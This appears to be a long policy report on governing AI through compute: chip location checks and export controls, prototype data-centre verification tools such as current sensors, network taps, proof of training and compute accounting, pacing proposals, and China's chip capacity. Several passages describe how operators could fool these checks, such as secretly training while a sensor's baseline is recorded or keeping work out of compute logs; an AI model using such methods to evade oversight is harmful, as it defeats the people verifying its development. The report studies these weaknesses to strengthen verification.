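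Nvidia can reach existing chips sooner through its customers. It announced in November that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would provide less than 0.5% of the world's AI compute. The new requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't cover universities, resellers or shell companies, which are among the most likely routes for smuggled chips. When Nvidia launched the tool in December 2025, it would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, but in his statement to the Senate, Huang describes the tool as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling.

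Another quick option is for BIS to make location checks a condition of an export, which Avellar notes it can do. Exporters now generally need licences to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS thinks diversion is more likely. Some sellers would accept such a condition willingly. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the Nvidia reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new licensing rules were another hurdle for honest customers in Malaysia, but that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped them get approval. BIS could apply the condition to new exports without waiting for Congress, and could ask applicants to extend the checks to chips they already own.

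These routes would do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install the software. A location check also cannot stop a chip from working. In 2025, Foster wanted a rule that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Such a rule would affect smuggled chips more, but it would need operating licences, which Ansari rates as still requiring research and development.

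Location checks don't depend on how companies train their models, but on whether the United States still wants to keep chips out of China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned in Transformer's 2025 article that this might not last, because the White House was then relaxing some controls. That seems less of a worry now that Congress is about to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China.

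### Who is using the chip?

A ping cannot show who is using a chip over the internet, or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were already remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

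The article goes too far in calling location tracking a mirage, since it is useful to know that a chip has left its approved country even without knowing what it was doing there. But better location checks could also push Chinese companies toward remote access, because riskier smuggling would give them more reason to rent chips that stay in their approved countries. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access therefore needs enforcement based on who the customers are and how much compute they use, rather than on where the chips are.

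Avellar separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and its use. To check the user, an exporter can search company records for hidden owners or links to restricted organisations. This works best before a sale and doesn't show who gains access to the chips later. To check the use, the exporter can compare the customer's stated use with public evidence about its business. Cloud companies could do the same with their own customers. A company with a real business in medical imaging would pass that check, even if it also used its chips to train a model for someone else.

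Pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. Smugglers often divert chips during shipping, and if a chip's first check is due only when its buyer installs it, they could have weeks or months before anyone notices it is missing.

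## Could data-centre verification be ready in time for an agreement?

A location check can show that a chip is in an approved data centre, but not what the chip is doing there. Companies or governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to check both. To verify a shutdown of the largest data centres, they could rely mostly on inspectors, electricity meters and satellites, which are all available now. To verify limits on training while data centres kept serving customers, they would need tools that in December 2026 were mostly prototypes or still at the research stage.

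### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that operators describe their declared work truthfully, for example that a model came from the training run they reported. They also have to confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, either on chips in a known data centre or at a hidden site. Many methods help with only one of these tasks. Repeating part of a declared training run, for instance, can show that the operator described it correctly, but not whether other chips in the same data centre are being used for undeclared work.

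The RAND paper covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors can leave smaller projects alone. Efficiency gains would soon make that threshold too high for an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability.

The table sorts the main methods by readiness, using Ansari's ratings where they exist.

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
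| Cloud billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | The developer rents from a cooperative company | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site and whether they are running | Inspectors know where the site is | Usable now |
| Power metering | That a site is running a large, steady load | Other work doesn't look the same | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Which jobs look like AI training | Nobody disguises them | Usable now with cooperative customers |
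| Current sensors on chips | Whether a chip departs from its declared work | Inspectors have an honest recording of that work | Tested on a small scale |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Prohibited work needs a lot of traffic | Needs research |
| Compute accounting against a hostile operator | Whether declared work explains all the chips' time | Inspectors know every chip and how efficiently it ran | Needs research |
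| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a given model | Inspectors can repeat parts of the run closely | Needs research |

### What existing equipment can do

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type, for how long and with what network connections. They need this information for billing and fraud detection. Ansari cites Sastry and colleagues' finding that it covers the main things a regulator would want to monitor.

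Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for weeks, so electricity meters can also help. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, or about 0.3% of what a modern site with 40,000 GPUs draws. A meter on the whole building could easily miss a project of that size running beside permitted work. It also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation that uses as much power. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

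Software that classifies workloads can do better. The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for recognising AI training comes from tests on ten types of model, using records from a computing cluster at MIT. Even at that accuracy, many alarms will be false when training is rare. Suppose 20 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the others, so only 28% of its alarms will be correct. That is good enough for choosing which customers to ask questions. Nobody has systematically tested how far the accuracy falls when customers deliberately disguise training, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

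Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and see whether machines are on. According to Ansari, researchers at MIRI rate periodic inspections as technologically ready. But inspections need many people, and an inspector cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

Baker and colleagues also propose using the large workforce that AI development requires to help verify compliance. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview employees and share intelligence. These methods need no new technology, but it is hard to predict how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

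### Prototypes that look more closely at the work

A sensor outside the chip can reveal more than a meter on the building. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in the cable it surrounds, to record 23.4 hours of a GPU idling, training and running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted activities, idling and inference. Inspectors using this approach don't need examples of cheating in advance, because anything unusual would raise an alarm.

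The system flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the system caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 40,000 chips each had a sensor that performed like this one, they would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large training run would probably cause.

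The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. If it leaves something out, the monitor keeps raising alarms during honest work, which makes the problem obvious. But Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work. Inspectors would therefore need to control what runs during the recording, which requires some cooperation from the operator, even though the sensor itself requires none.

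Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other, and a device that both sides had vetted would compare it with the declared job. Some versions could fit existing chips, although the strongest, such as FlexHEG, need redesigned hardware beside the chip. Taps suit ordinary training because the chips communicate constantly. They would capture less data if an operator used methods that need little communication. Proving from this traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else is a central problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

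In a proof of training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during the run and records the data used in each interval between saves. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one and compares the results with the saved weights. If 5% of the intervals were false, an inspector who repeated 60 intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of picking at least one false one.

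The inspector also needs somewhere to repeat the work. Ansari describes a proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because checking the work with cryptographic proofs alone would take far too much computing. Results can differ slightly between machines, so the check has to allow small mismatches. A developer might design data or code to cheat such a partial check, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for this.

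Cryptographic proofs look more promising for inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests it as one tool for verifying limits on AI development. But these proofs would not show what the company's other chips were doing.

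*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking only that monitored chips run permitted models. These checks could support a worldwide pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into the easier problem. Caution also makes sense for a technical reason. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into inference, so an agreement would need to control what happens to a model's answers as well as which model produced them.

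### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

In compute accounting, inspectors look for chip time that the declared work doesn't explain. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for 6.5 million, inspectors have to find out whether the other 700,000 were idle, since that is equivalent to nearly 1,000 chips running all month.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) apply this idea to whole companies. They want AI companies to use a smaller share of their compute to make AI more capable, and propose regular audited disclosures so that others can check whether a company is doing so.

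The company starts by logging everything it runs. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The entry for a research job also identifies its owner, code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents it started. The entry for an answer to a customer adds the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the answer. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

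The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. AI systems would do part of the classification and people would do the rest. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work, since companies could otherwise label much of their research as safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks that it hasn't started using.

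Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, and 4% each on checking for misuse and on other research. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% produces customer answers that the company later trains on. The disclosure would include an estimate of its error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear.

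An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it into financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. They expect this to lead chief executives to investigate their own companies more carefully.

Dean and Larsen still consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a much stronger motive to cheat. Executives could lie, and employees could hide work from executives. They are especially worried about two problems that don't require an outright lie. A company might get capabilities work done on compute outside its accounts, or classify that work as something else. Descriptions of randomly chosen projects would help auditors find misclassified work, but not work that never entered the log.

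Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a stronger audit has to establish that the compute auditors can see follows the declared allocation, and that there is no significant compute they can't see. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company was under strong pressure to cheat. Their estimate is for a proposed system and doesn't come from a trial.

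Whether an error of 6% is small enough depends on the agreement. Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) considers a cap of 15% on capabilities research. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%. That would be 40% over the cap, but still about two thirds less than the 64% in the example.

The same error would be far too large for verifying a ban on individual training runs. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Compute accounts this accurate could show that a company had greatly reduced its research, but not that it had avoided training one prohibited model.

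### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, so they would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

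Other proposals to slow, or "pace", AI development limit different things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. It suggests a government might enforce the pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which is simpler to check than a percentage split. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree to a limit on pretraining loss until they are better at monitoring and understanding their models.

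Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a version of this limit internally, waiting 14 days after it trains a new frontier model before using the model for capabilities research.

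elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare delays of this kind, though usually measured in months, with caps on research compute. They tentatively find caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect in the long term.

Lifland argues that checking a delay requires nearly the same accounting as checking a compute cap, even though a delay seems easier to check. An auditor has to know that no internal job is using the restricted model, which means separating internal work from customers' work and accounting for all the compute. The company might also do its research through a public product, either its own or a competitor's. Lifland makes an exception for extreme measures such as switching the GPUs off. The argument is convincing for rules that companies have a strong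 reason to break, but a company can begin a voluntary two-week delay without waiting for an audit system.

Lifland also objects to delaying training while other research continues. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed, so a six-week delay in training could slow progress by much less than six weeks. Meanwhile, other companies or governments might steal the methods.

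A limit on pretraining loss would have its own verification problem. Kaplan points out that a developer could make the loss look worse through small changes to training, without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Auditors would have to examine how the company trained the model as well as the loss it reported.

### Can evaluators replace missing hardware?

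Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which will let them test unreleased models, often the most capable ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, Fable 5.2. That gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so an evaluator who could test only public models would miss a substantial gain in capability.

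Evaluators with this access can do some of the work intended for verification hardware, without needing a new chip. They can read the logs, ask engineers why they classified a job as safety research, and test the resulting model. METR's investigation of Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a lot this way, even if they can't publish all of it. For a company that wants to prove it has slowed down, evaluators and compute accounts together are probably good enough to start with.

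Evaluators are a much weaker substitute when the company wants to cheat. They cannot examine chips that they don't know about, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave. A law could guarantee their access, but they would still need chip registers, cloud records or intelligence to find hidden compute.

The United States and China are also unlikely to give each other's evaluators the access an employee has to models with military uses. Sensors and guarantee processors are attractive partly because they could confirm a few facts without revealing the rest. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits, in which the highest level includes short-notice inspections, tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. A treaty between rivals would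 need auditing close to that level, unless the treaty just kept the chips switched off.

### How long would a treaty need?

| Source | What has to be ready | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Relatively little |
| Baker and colleagues | On-chip features, network taps and sensors | Substantial research and new infrastructure |
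| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | Verification technology for a US–China agreement | 1–2 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processors and enclosures on existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips with stronger security, in most of the compute in use | 2–5 years |

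Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so one failure would not ruin the whole system. But they expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further.

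*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the US–China proposal that relies on monitored data centres, gives the shortest estimate for the technology. It estimates that the tools would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029 if a serious programme began in January 2027. The proposal aims to track 98.5% of chips. The other 1.5%, as a share of world compute at the end of 2026, is equivalent to about 780,000 H100s, enough for 19 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

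Sensors and compute accounts might be ready in one to two years, but that seems optimistic for a system that could withstand a hostile government. Researchers have working demonstrations of several parts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss confidential computing, repeated computation, sensors and cryptographic proofs. Someone would still have to combine the parts, manufacture them in large numbers and have experts try to defeat them.

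Governments could sign an agreement before all the verification tools are ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centres to be turned back on. But shutting them down would be extremely expensive, so governments might refuse to sign until the tools were ready.

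### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed a similar sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in November 1981 and signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect in June 1988, and inspectors were visiting missile sites by July, less than seven months after the signing. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

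Verification was harder at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had made the SS-20 missile banned by the INF Treaty and still made the permitted SS-25. Part of the SS-25 looked like part of the SS-20 from outside. American inspectors began watching the factory's exits in July 1988, but the X-ray machine that let them see inside the missile containers wasn't working until early 1990, about 20 months after the treaty took effect. Inspectors could quickly confirm that the two countries were destroying missiles, but they needed special equipment to check a factory that was allowed to keep making a similar product. A treaty that allowed inference or small training runs would create the same kind of problem at thousands of sites, and software is much harder to identify than a missile.

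The parties to the INF Treaty also had more time to correct its weaknesses, because the missiles it banned were no easier to build in 1990 than in 1988. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability will fall about 20-fold in 20 months. If the equipment for verifying an AI treaty took 20 months to arrive, inspectors would have to monitor clusters one twentieth of the size the negotiators had planned for.

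## Does control over chips still matter as algorithms improve?

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, hardware that no government tracks will eventually provide enough of it. A wider safety margin or a faster inspectorate would only delay this. This is the main argument against governing AI through chips, and its arithmetic is hard to dispute. It leaves open whether the delay is worthwhile and whether control over chips is still useful once a capability has spread.

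### Hooker's and Mueller's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that regulators can't say how much compute makes a model risky, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a program that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. By 2024 small language models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

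Comparing parameters overstates the saving in compute, though. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B had 4% of Falcon's parameters but used 19% of its compute. That is still a fivefold saving between models released seven months apart, although Falcon may have been inefficient.

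Hooker also points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified its choice of threshold. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This threshold would keep up with the frontier, but it could stop covering older capabilities that are still dangerous. Hooker goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* and disputes the assumption that more compute always improves performance.

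Restrictions might even speed up the efficiency gains that undermine them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute, and that export controls do the same for Chinese researchers. The effect is probably real for companies that cannot buy enough chips, but it is likely to be small for everyone else, because compute is so expensive that they already try hard to save it.

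Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, objects to any attempt to control AI capabilities, through chips or otherwise. In Mueller's view, "AI" is a label for many uses of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. To control AI capabilities, a government would have to control all four, and no state has authority over the whole system. Attempts to gain that authority would concentrate power and restrict free expression and competition. Mueller would instead regulate specific applications of machine learning.

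Ansari calls Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. But the argument overstates the problem as of 2026. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out, so a government can regulate those chips and leave ordinary computers alone. Mueller's argument gets stronger as efficiency improves. If ten H100s were enough to train a dangerous model, a chip regulator would have to monitor universities and small companies, and would start to need powers like the ones Mueller describes.

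Regulating applications can work for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the bank operates in public, but it does little about someone who secretly uses a model to design a weapon.

### Capabilities spread, but leaders can stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) accept that capabilities spread, but reply to the sceptics that efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect means that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect means that the same money buys better performance each year. Small developers can therefore reach old capabilities, while those with the most compute reach new ones first.

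Suppose capability X takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and capability Y takes 100 times as much. Suppose also that efficiency improves sixfold a year, everyone has the same methods, and nobody's compute grows. A leading company could put 10^26 FLOP into a training run, a smaller company 10^24, and an individual 10^22, which is about as much as one H100 can do in a year.

| Developer | Compute per training run | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
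|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 10^26 FLOP | Now | After 2.6 years |
| Smaller company | 10^24 FLOP | After 2.6 years | After 5.1 years |
| Individual | 10^22 FLOP | After 5.1 years | After 7.7 years |

At this rate efficiency improves 100-fold in about 2.6 years, so the smaller company reaches X just as the leader reaches Y. In reality the leader's compute also grows. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the leader would reach Y after about 1.7 years. The smaller company would still reach X after 2.6 years, because the leader's extra chips do not slow it down.

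Hardware controls can change these dates. If a government cut the smaller company's compute by another factor of ten, the company would still reach X, but about 15 months later. A control like this can preserve a lead or delay the spread of a capability, but it cannot permanently prevent that spread.

The time gained also depends on the pace of progress. A developer with *R* times less compute than the leader reaches the same capability log *R* / log *a* years later, where *a* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, the smaller company would reach X only 1.7 years after the leader. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability, but everyone else would have less time to prepare.

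Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". During this period, leading developers could test their models, warn governments and build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could make companies that manufacture DNA screen their orders, so that knowing how to design a pathogen wouldn't be enough to make one. Mueller recommends a similar measure, and chip controls would give governments time to put it in place.

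### When a lead gives little protection

Sometimes an attacker has the advantage even with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a less capable one. In that case, having the better model doesn't protect anyone, and governments would need to stop the weaker model from spreading.

A lead can also shrink if improving an ability stops being useful past some point. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and everyone else could catch up. If a model is already good enough at some kind of attack, a better one may add little to either the attack or the defence.

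The smaller company's delay could be longer or shorter than in the example, which unrealistically assumes that everyone has the same methods. Leading companies have become more secretive, which makes it harder for smaller developers to benefit from new methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. But if a leader releases a model's weights, or a thief steals them, others get the capability without any training compute, so limits on training chips would not stop them. If the leader released X after one year, the smaller company would have it about 19 months earlier than in the table.

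A pause is harder still, because if the leading company stopped at X for safety reasons while methods kept improving, the smaller company would catch up in 2.6 years. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a voluntary pause works only while few developers have the capability, and that a long one might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. A lead is more useful to a government that wants to stay ahead than to one that wants to stop the race.

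### Do researchers need chips to find better algorithms?

If compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as Kaplan believes, chip controls could slow the progress that makes them obsolete.

Past discoveries suggest that limiting access to chips might slow algorithmic progress only a little. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper needed. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about a day and a half. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's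 memory between chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could have found under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit set at the computing speed of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware.

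Counting improvements treats them all as equally valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the switch to the transformer explained most of the missing efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and both of Barnett's limits would have allowed the original work on it. A cap that blocked half of all improvements could therefore have blocked much less than half of the progress. However, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers needed far more compute to find out how good it was than to invent it.

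Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at leading companies, everything after pretraining and most of that later testing. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical improvement of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, though researchers would probably adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier.

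Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find a much larger role for compute. They study METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments that also use compute:

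Growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute)

Here γ measures how much the time horizon grows with effective compute, λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both terms in the brackets depend on compute, so if its growth rate halves, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, the rate of progress also halves and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

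Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

The same model implies that a single cut in compute causes a fixed delay. If a country's compute were cut to a tenth and then grew fourfold a year as before, the country would fall about 20 months behind and then progress at its old pace. To keep increasing the delay, another government would have to slow the growth of that country's compute year after year.

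The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute on logarithmic scales, which fits the theory, but they don't consider two families decisive. The model also assumes that researchers' labour doesn't limit progress, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster without more chips. That assumption matters a lot if AI systems are already doing much of the research.

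Tadepalli takes a middle position by counting both labour and compute, using a formula in which compute has an exponent of 0.45. If a company's labour stayed the same, halving its research compute would slow software progress by 27%, and cutting that compute to a tenth would slow progress by 65%. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

These results are more compatible than they look, because Barnett measured the compute used for individual successes, while a leading company has to test many ideas to find out which work at scale. Cutting its compute would probably slow it down a lot. A company that copies published methods avoids most of that testing, so the same cut would do much less to stop it from catching up. Chip controls therefore look more promising for slowing the frontier than for keeping known methods from spreading.

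### How many chips can China make?

Control over chips can also weaken if more countries learn to make advanced ones. China is the most likely to do so, and Huawei is its largest designer of AI chips.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Together, the gaps in chip numbers and speed give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new compute as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total compute produced.

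Huawei's main obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, cannot fit transistors as close together as TSMC can, because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030. In the meantime, Huawei plans to make larger chips, design them to compute with less precise numbers, and connect up to 8,192 of them into one system. Nvidia connects 72 of its faster chips in a single cabinet. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its Ascend chips before 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to do so.

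In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated how much power the buildings can use from the size and number of cooling units, and worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the working chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

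The gap matters much less for a single training run. At 30% of peak speed, 81,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. At the low end of the estimate, the same run would take about 15 weeks. The campus seems to have enough compute to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, if its owner knew Anthropic's methods and Huawei's software worked well at that scale. But China lacks the compute to run many experiments and serve many customers at the same time.

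China has plenty of electricity, which makes it easier to use less efficient chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. But extra power helps only if there are chips to use it, and chip manufacturing will probably remain a tighter limit than electricity for several years.

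Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's remote access to foreign data centres amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips are each half as fast as an H100, a year of its production would equal 750,000 H100s, less than the rented compute. However, the forecast dates from October, before the United States restricted such rentals.

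These other sources of compute may explain why Chinese models have been so close to the frontier. If Chinese developers really had 25 times less compute and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the formula from the earlier example would put them about 22 months behind. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months, which implies a compute disadvantage of only about 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold. Parekh attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers for training. Washington and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026, and Parekh shows the lead growing to nine months. If the lead grows much further, that will be good evidence that compute still matters, but the sceptics will have a stronger case if Chinese companies stay close with fewer foreign chips.

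### Do export controls speed up Chinese chip making?

Critics argue that by cutting off Nvidia's chips, the United States helps Huawei win customers it would otherwise have struggled to get. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Huawei had become central to China's AI industry, as Parekh notes.

It is difficult to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Beijing made domestic chip production a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first controls on AI chips. It has also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let into China, which suggests it would favour Huawei even without the controls.

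Controls on chips and controls on manufacturing equipment also have opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many good chips SMIC can make for it. As long as the lack of machines limits production, extra customers probably can't raise Huawei's output much. The critics' argument is more convincing over a longer period, because those customers also provide money and experience that could help Chinese companies develop their own machines. If Chinese machines arrive soon after 2030, that will be close to when the window for chip controls closes in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, in about 2032.

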